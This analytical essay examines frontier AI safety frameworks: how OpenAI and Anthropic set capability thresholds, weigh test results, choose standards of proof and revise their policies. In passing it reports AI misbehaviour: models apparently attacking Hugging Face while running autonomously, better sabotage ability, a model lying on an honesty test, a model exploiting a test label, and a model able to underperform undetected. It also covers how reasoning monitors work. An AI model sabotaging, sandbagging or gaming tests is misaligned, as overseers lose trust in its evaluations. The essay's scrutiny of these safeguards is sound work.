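OpenAI's defence depended on its assessment of the model's long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged in the system card that it had neither robust tests nor a set threshold for this capability. It relied instead on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these proxies, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgment.

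The other evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. But when the security company Irregular tested its ability to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, and the testers had to tell it to continue.

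The evidence does not settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, so the outcome depended on the burden of proof. OpenAI assumed that the model was dangerous at hacking because it could not rule that out, but assumed that it was safe on autonomy because it had not seen evidence of the capability. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the same way as hacking, the lack of a good test would have been a reason to apply the safeguards. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, found that it was better at sabotage than earlier models, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. But Apollo's sabotage tests used short tasks, so they are not direct evidence of long-range autonomy.

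The passage could plausibly be an innocent drafting mistake. OpenAI disclosed the problem itself, in the same document that accepted a High classification on uncertain evidence. It also disclosed that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report. But its interpretation removed a requirement it had not met, and it published that interpretation on the day of the release. A correction would have been more convincing if OpenAI had made it before the model was ready.

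### What came of the complaint

California's Attorney General, who would bring any case under SB 53, took no public position at the time. A representative told Nolan that the office could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

The question came up again in July after the attack on Hugging Face. Johnston told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, and OpenAI already rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity. Even under OpenAI's own interpretation from February, that combination would seem to require the misalignment safeguards. But the clause covers only "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI was evaluating the models when they attacked, so a developer could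 argue that a test is not a deployment.

Around the same time, OpenAI learned that its existing tests could miss problems in models that work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that limited internal use of one such model revealed new kinds of failure, and that the company paused access. This was a different model, so the episode does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but it does make the earlier reliance on proxies look less safe.

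In August, OpenAI announced much stronger monitoring. Its earlier system focused on the internal uses OpenAI considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

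OpenAI has therefore made clearer improvements to its practice than to the framework's wording. In February it promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions, but it still appears to be using the April 2025 version.

### Scoring the frameworks

Vague commitments are common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team worked at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

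Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

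All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to express this tolerance as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might say it will accept no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack costing $1 billion. The study found that companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead, without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a company has set a capability threshold too high, and they can't easily notice if it later accepts more risk.

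Judging by the scores, scientific difficulty seems to explain only part of the vagueness. Risk analysis requires new science, and even the best practices in that area combined score only 39 per cent. But the median company was furthest behind the best practice in governance, which mostly requires no new science because companies in other industries worked out long ago who should make decisions and who should check them.

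The study scored companies' written commitments rather than their safety, so a careful company that wrote little down would score badly. Several companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since revised their frameworks. SaferAI staff chose a demanding standard that three of the study's co-authors had helped develop. The staff acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

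Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher conclusion about OpenAI in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. "Guarantee" is a strict test. The framework has many requirements, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk, so the text alone cannot guarantee that a particular safeguard will be in place. The company may still apply the safeguards, as it did with Astra.

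### The case for open wording

The main argument for open wording is that a precise threshold written too early may measure the wrong thing. Google DeepMind says that its framework rests on "early and evolving research" and that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. It may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific mitigations, because it can't always predict which ones will suit more advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds "can be challenging". The forum represents the developers, which benefit from discretion, but these thresholds are still difficult to set and evaluate.

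The tests of GPT-5.3-Codex are good evidence for this argument. The model did no better than its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles, a standard test of cyber skills, but the pass rate on simulated attacks against whole networks rose from 53 to 80 per cent. If OpenAI had defined High in 2025 as a score on the puzzles, it could have missed the improvement that led it to apply stronger safeguards.

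Even when a threshold is a precise number, developers can dispute which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time, just under the limit. That could be a coincidence, but developers have an incentive to aim just below a published number.

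Strict thresholds can also put pressure on the people who apply them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, said its strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended SB 53 by arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so the details are better left to technologists.

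These are good reasons to avoid tying a threshold to one test score, but they don't justify every kind of vagueness in the frameworks. A developer can specify the attacker and the baseline's date without better science. OpenAI did both for its High threshold in biology, but did neither for its High threshold in cybersecurity, which is in the same table. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began with a condition that OpenAI stated in one column and left out of the next. A reliable test for long-range autonomy may take years to develop, but OpenAI could have stated in a sentence whether the safeguards applied in the meantime.

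## From test results to "reached", "not reached" and "cannot rule out"

Even when everyone agrees on what a capability threshold means, someone has to decide whether a set of test results puts a model above it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no formula for this. Their staff choose the tests, pick a score on each that should cause concern, decide what to do with odd results, and weigh the evidence as a whole. They also need a standard of proof. A developer can apply safeguards only once it has shown that a model has reached the threshold, or it can apply them unless it has shown that the model has not. Inconclusive evidence leads to safeguards only under the second standard.

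### Choosing the test and its pass mark

In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic both use a set of questions about virology experiments from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio gave the questions to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1 per cent. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 per cent, which OpenAI rounded to 31 and used as its indicative threshold. Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), set its mark at the experts' average. A model scoring 25 per cent would be above Anthropic's mark and below OpenAI's. Opus 4.5 scored 48 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 56, so the choice no longer matters for the newest models, but it could have decided the result for an earlier one.

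Another of OpenAI's biology tests sets its threshold at 36.4 per cent, the 80th percentile score among only 12 experts. That figure depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores, so a different group of 12 could easily have moved it by several points.

Developers also have to decide how to score a refusal. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80 per cent. Astra refused or sidestepped many of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to, so its result depends on how those responses are scored.

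| Treatment of refusals | Astra's score | Compared with 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 63% (38 of 60) | Below |
| Leave out | 86% (38 of 44) | Above |
| Count as right | 90% (54 of 60) | Above |

OpenAI published the top and bottom figures and relied on the bottom one. The middle figure can be calculated from those two if refusals account for the whole gap between them. SecureBio used the same scoring method in its own tests of Astra. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, but it credits Astra with 16 answers it never gave. Anthropic reduces this problem by also testing versions of a model without the refusal training and reporting the highest score among all versions.

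Human scores are a less useful guide for the Critical threshold in biology, because that threshold concerns help that would let an expert develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI set three of its four marks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called them preliminary. In one test, a model predicts how mutations change the function of a well-studied protein. A perfect prediction scores 1, OpenAI's mark is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. Astra also fell short on the other three tests, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

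A low score can also reflect a fault in the test. On an older test of protein binding, Astra scored zero, although its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent. OpenAI found that some development versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software that each question had exactly one right answer, a fact the test was supposed to conceal. OpenAI has since retired the test.

### Tests that models outgrow

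Anthropic has used two kinds of test. A rule-out test is one that any dangerous model should be able to pass, so failing it is evidence that a model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and passing it is evidence that a model has reached the threshold. The same test can be used for both purposes. On a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent as ruling out the lower of its two biological thresholds and a score above 80 per cent as ruling it in. Scores in between called for more evaluation.

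When a model passes a rule-out test, the developer loses a reason to think it safe, although the result does not show that the model is dangerous. Opus 4.5 passed such a test on a suite of AI research tasks. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.604. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the capability threshold, partly because of a survey of 18 heavy users on its staff.

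Anthropic would count the threshold as ruled out by the survey if fewer than half of the 18 respondents thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of its effect on productivity was below threefold. The result would therefore have been the same if eight of them had said the model could already do the job. None did, and the median estimate was a doubling, so the loose criterion made no difference that time. It would be a poor safeguard in a closer case, because eight informed colleagues saying yes would be a strong warning.

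When models approach the maximum score on a test, developers call it saturated and often retire it. This is reasonable, since a test that every new model passes can't distinguish between them. But the timing can affect a finding. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold for High on three biology tests. OpenAI thinks two of them may be saturated, but still counted them. If it had retired those two beforehand, Astra would have exceeded the threshold on one of the two remaining tests, which is a weaker case for a High classification.

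As tests become less informative, the decision depends more on people's judgement. For Opus 4.5, a team of Anthropic's specialists in dangerous capabilities wrote the report, a separate team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. Internal criticism is useful, but outsiders can't repeat it. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of Opus 4.5's successor, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on safeguards but thought the process behind it was "breaking down".

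### Acting on proof or on doubt

The standard of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. A developer that adds safeguards only when it is 95 per cent sure that a model has reached a threshold is, in effect, treating unnecessary safeguards as 19 times worse than missing ones. It would accept a 94 per cent risk of leaving a dangerous model without safeguards to avoid a 6 per cent risk of wasting effort. A developer that adds safeguards unless it is 95 per cent sure that the model is below the threshold treats missing safeguards as 19 times worse than unnecessary ones. Since these thresholds concern harms such as thousands of deaths, the second rule seems closer to what most people would want.

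The choice also affects a developer's incentive to test. If safeguards are required only once a model is proven dangerous, a developer that runs few or weak tests will seldom find that proof, and so avoids the cost of the safeguards. A developer has more reason to test well if safeguards apply until it can rule the danger out, because poor testing then leaves it paying for them.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 put the burden of proof on the developer. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. OpenAI has used the same approach in practice, as when it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

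In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise five early frameworks for neglecting false negatives, cases in which a model has a dangerous ability but the tests miss it. They argue that a test score shows the least a model can do, and that developers too often treat it as the most. They would like each developer to estimate the chance that it has missed a dangerous ability. Their criticism is partly out of date for OpenAI, because they reviewed its 2023 framework and the company now treats its results as a lower bound. A model may also underperform when it recognises a test, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being detected when told to.

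No finite set of tests can prove that an ability is absent, so a developer that took "unless ruled out" literally would have to put every model under its strictest safeguards. In practice, developers tolerate a limited amount of doubt. For example, Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, because it considered Sonnet 4's improvements too modest to come near the threshold.

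### An example with 41 bugs

Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs in OpenAI's debugging test, but a single score can leave doubt about a model's true success rate. If those bugs are a fair sample of the ones OpenAI's researchers meet, Astra's true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than its score.

Statisticians express this with a confidence interval. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

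( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

where *p* is the score, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p* = 0.7805 and *n* = 41, it runs from about 63 to 88 per cent.

OpenAI did not state its indicative threshold for this test, so suppose it was 85 per cent. Astra's score is below that, so a developer that looked only at the score would report "not reached". But the interval includes 85, so a developer that acts unless it can rule out the threshold would apply the safeguards. The table shows what three rules would require at different scores.

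| Bugs fixed | Score | 95% interval | Act only if ruled in | Act if the score passes 85% | Act unless ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73% | 58–84% | No | No | No |
| 32 | 78% | 63–88% | No | No | Yes |
| 35 | 85% | 72–93% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 98% | 87–100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any result from 31 to 39 bugs fixed is inconclusive by this standard, so the test is conclusive only for models that score well below 85 per cent or close to 100. A larger test would narrow the interval. If Astra had fixed 320 bugs out of 410, its score would be the same, but the interval would run from 74 to 82 per cent, which excludes 85.

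The calculation probably understates the real uncertainty, because OpenAI did not draw the bugs at random and fixing bugs is only one part of research. OpenAI's finding could still be right, because the company had four other tests and its actual threshold might have been 90 per cent, which this interval does exclude.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without determining whether the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or using such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 performed clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to these weapons. Some outside testers also reported that its behavior was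 qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Neither observation proved that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but together they meant Anthropic could not rule it out.

The company therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of protections it had in use. Separate AI models checked users' questions and Opus 4's answers, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous biological information. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would take longer to copy the model and be easier to catch.

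Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He added that the model was close enough that the company could not rule the risk out. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

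Precautionary classification was especially useful here. Anthropic expected its evaluations to take longer as models came closer to a threshold, and waiting for proof would have left the public exposed. The company had begun preparing protections after Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them. It accepted that they would use extra computing power and occasionally block harmless questions. Because the protections were largely ready, being cautious at launch added less of a burden than it would have for an unprepared developer.

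### A ratio of 1.97 against a mark of 2

Anthropic's next biological threshold, CBRN-4, concerned substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately well-funded state. To test for it, Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had help from a model and a control group did not. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and its scoring. Anthropic announced in advance that it would treat the result as an important signal if the experts with the model either averaged more than twice the control group's score or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

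| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model | 0.498 | 0.668 | – |
| Ratio to the control group | 1.82 | 1.97 | more than 2 |
| Critical failures | 8.36 | 5.8 | fewer than 4.5 |

Both models stayed below the threshold of 2, Opus 4.5 only narrowly, at 1.97. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for the ratios, and they are needed when a result is this close. Dividing 0.668 by 1.97 gives a control-group average of about 0.339. If that group had averaged 0.333, the ratio would have passed 2.

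Trials like this are usually small. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier trial on acquiring biological weapons had groups of eight to ten people. If each group in the virology trial had nine, and individual scores typically varied by about 0.15 around the group's average, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would run from roughly 1.4 to 2.7. One member of the control group scoring 0.06 lower would have pushed the ratio above 2. These inputs are assumptions, but under any plausible ones, a trial this small could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.

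The comparison between the two models is also shaky. Everyone in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, a different time limit from the earlier trial, and Anthropic said this might explain some of the difference. The control group's implied average rose from about 0.27 to 0.34, which would fit with people having more time. The experts with Opus 4.5 scored 2.4 times the earlier control group's implied average, but that ratio would overstate the model's effect if extra time helped everyone.

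Anthropic's main defence is that its marks were very conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. This argument has some merit. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, a group averaging 4.5 of them would produce a flawless protocol about once in 180 attempts, and a group averaging 5.8 about once in 1,100. But real failures are neither independent nor equally likely, and the best expert in a group may be far better than the average. Anthropic also noted that a good written protocol may not lead to success in a laboratory.

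Although 1.97 is below 2, the company wrote that ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" for Opus 4.5 than it would like. It attributed much of the uncertainty to its limited knowledge of how state weapons programmes work, since governments restrict that information. It still concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, and kept it at ASL-3.

### How OpenAI reached its finding on Astra

When OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it had only preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and the opinions of experts. Without waiting for more evidence, it paused work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Monitors read the model's reasoning and could trigger an intervention by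 security staff.

OpenAI had collected much stronger evidence by 1 September, when it announced that Astra had reached the threshold, although some of its automated tests were less informative than they looked. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

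The most direct evidence came from two tests on real software. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas. In the first test, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser and run commands on the computer underneath. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

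These results fit the first route to Critical, which concerns zero-day exploits. They nearly prove the ability for two systems, but the threshold requires "many" systems, and outside testers' results were mixed.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a modern phone. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Astra and Sol also had similar success rates at evading detection, 52 and 51 per cent.

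| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of its targets and up to 64 copies of the model to share the work, and the two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened". There were also only seven Elite challenges. By the method used in the debugging example, a score of zero out of seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35 per cent. Still, a developer that wanted to avoid a Critical finding could have quoted Irregular's sentence about fully hardened targets and continued to say that the evidence was inconclusive. OpenAI published Irregular's result in its system card and still made the Critical finding.

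Later evidence supports that decision. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, which gives an interval of 76 to 100 per cent for its success rate. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

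Zero Energy is more relevant to the other route to Critical, in which a model is given a broad goal and plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. It is limited as evidence because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start. A real company's security team might have noticed the intrusion, especially given Irregular's results on evasion. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

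### Where the next level begins

A "cannot rule out" judgment led to earlier safeguards for both Opus 4 and Astra. Opus 4 had its extra protections from the day of its release, and OpenAI placed work on Astra under stricter controls 25 days before the formal finding. If OpenAI had waited for the browser and operating-system results, it would have trained and tested a model with Critical abilities under rules meant for a weaker one.

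The phrase is much less helpful for deciding when the next level up begins. A precautionary classification can last indefinitely, because once the safeguards are in place, a developer has little reason to find out whether the model needs them. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the ability to help with known chemical and biological weapons. Safeguard decisions now depend on whether a model can help with novel weapons, and the tests for that are newer and harder to interpret.

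If it is unclear whether a model has reached one level, a developer can also postpone promises that depend on reaching it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next set of standards, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that in May 2025 the company treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4, although its policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A developer can test for a dangerous ability before it has settled on the matching safeguards, but without a public definition, readers could not check what Anthropic had ruled out. A developer could argue that the promise was not yet due because it had only *treated* a model as ASL-3 and had not reached that level.

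Opus 4.5 is the harder case for Anthropic. The company described its policy as requiring stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. Its conclusion that Opus 4.5 "does not cross" CBRN-4 is weaker than that, since a model that does not cross a threshold can still be just below it. The system card is also inconsistent. It describes the rule-out as less clear than Anthropic would like, but elsewhere it places current models "significantly far away" from CBRN-4. Only the second description matches the policy's requirement, and it may be left over from an earlier card.

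Similar doubts had been enough for Anthropic to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. The doubts about Opus 4.5 may have been smaller, but Anthropic gave no probability for either model. The ASL-3 protections were ready when Anthropic released Opus 4, but it was still preparing for CBRN-4, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.5*, who called the decision to stay at ASL-3 "non-trivial". This suggests that a developer's willingness to say "cannot rule out" may depend on whether it is ready for the consequences. It doesn't show bad faith, since a company can't apply safeguards it hasn't built.

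With Astra, OpenAI applied "cannot rule out" to its highest level, Critical, where the consequences were expensive. Its framework does not spell out whether a model that *might* be Critical requires the same halt in development as one that is. OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra, and on 28 August it restarted the large training run it had paused, four days before it announced that the model had reached the threshold. This probably complied with the framework, because the new requirements were in place by then. A less careful developer could use this ambiguity to keep training for months while its evaluation remained unfinished.

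## Changing the framework, the test or the claim afterwards

After publication, a speaker can withdraw a claim, and a developer can rewrite a threshold, weaken the duty behind it, or decide that a particular model falls outside the rule. All of these have happened since 2025, usually for reasons that make some sense. To tell a correction from an attempt to avoid an obligation, it helps to check when the change was made and whether the old wording would have required more of a model then in preparation.

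### The Erdős posts

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks them, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers by searching the literature. Weil deleted the post within days.

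The mistake seems to have arisen in retelling. Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the searches, had accurately described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil called them "previously unsolved". "Found" is also ambiguous, since a person can find a proof in a library or by thinking of it. There is no evidence that Weil knew the stronger reading was false.

The retraction had no effect on safeguards because the original claim had not triggered any. OpenAI's framework does not track mathematical ability. Critics could correct the claim quickly because anyone could look up the papers. Nobody keeps a similar public list for "automated research intern", so a mistaken claim of that kind could go uncorrected for much longer.

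The retraction is also poor evidence that AI cannot do new mathematics now. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

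### Nine versions of one policy

Changing a safety framework matters more than deleting a post, because safeguards depend on the framework's wording. Anthropic keeps a detailed public record of its changes, which makes it the easiest developer to criticise for them. Its changelog lists nine versions of its policy from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them in 2026. The table covers most of the revisions, based on the changelog and the notices that Anthropic (2026) published with them.

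| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Reaching the threshold for autonomous replication now led to more testing instead of stricter safeguards | The ability, at that level, did not call for stricter safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 protections |
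| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Described as a minor revision |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Firm commitments on future safeguards replaced by Risk Reports, safety goals and advice to the industry | One developer cannot control the total risk alone |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Readers had pointed out that the wording was unclear |
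| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Not given in the notice |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |

The revisions have both strengthened and weakened the framework. Version 2.1 added a threshold and version 3.2 gave an oversight body more power, while versions 2.0 and 2.2 reduced the company's commitments.

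With version 2.0, Anthropic also published a list of times it had not fully complied with the first policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, and had left basic techniques out of some tests. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed at most minimal risk to the safety of its models.

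Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, arguing that the extra three days had produced better tests and that rushed ones were worse. The reason is plausible, and Anthropic volunteered the information. But a developer that relaxes each rule it breaks will always appear to comply, and that would be much more worrying with a model close to a threshold.

### The security standard in May 2025

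On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections. Eight days earlier, it had amended a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against.

The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new one excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled engineer who planned to steal the model for money, or an employee with modest skills whom a foreign agency was blackmailing.

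The amendment changed what Anthropic's ASL-3 controls had to achieve, but Anthropic did not abandon protection against insiders. The controls it had planned in October 2024 included an insider-threat programme and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it.

The timing has two reasonable explanations. Staff preparing to certify a standard have to work out exactly what it covers, so they are likely to notice problems with the wording just before it applies. A company that could not meet the old standard would also have changed it then. Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating whether its controls met the previous wording, but its notice described the change without explaining why it was needed.

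Anthropic addressed insiders again in version 3.0 of its policy. For AI that can dramatically speed up research, it recommends that developers guard against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This recommendation is in the policy's industry column, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone.

### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI notes that version 3.0 of the policy no longer contains this language. Anthropic also moved a demanding level of security, meant to stop theft by states, from its own commitments to the measures it lists for the industry, though it kept the protections it already had.

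Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from the policy without giving a reason. The change was smaller than it sounds because, as Anterola and colleagues show, Anthropic had acknowledged in version 2.2 that cyber abilities could pose serious risks but had not decided on the threshold or the safeguards. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

The decision looked badly timed six weeks later, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. No threshold required the restrictions, and outsiders had no written standard for judging whether they were sufficient or when Anthropic could lift them.

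The change to the AI research threshold had a more direct effect. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". A model above that threshold would have required an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold. The remaining threshold was roughly the next level up in the old policy.

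Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its strongest models, and version 3.0 added a threshold for high-stakes sabotage, which a model can reach as soon as such sabotage becomes plausible. Much of the analysis therefore continued. The main loss was the old policy's requirement that Anthropic show it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic can now conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

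Version 3.1 narrowed the remaining threshold for AI research, or at least ruled out a broader reading of it. A model reached the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic explained on 2 April that this meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. Five days later it announced Mythos Preview, which its staff estimated had raised their productivity about fourfold. The model might have reached the threshold under the reading Anthropic had just ruled out.

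"AI progress" more naturally refers to the technology than to the people who build it, so the clarification was not necessarily a trick. But Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, even though it may have determined the result for the company's next model.

### The case for dropping a promise

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was its argument, described earlier, against pausing alone. The company also found its previous lists of required controls "overly rigid". GovAI reports a further argument, that the prospect of very costly safeguards or even a pause had given Anthropic a reason not to admit reaching a threshold.

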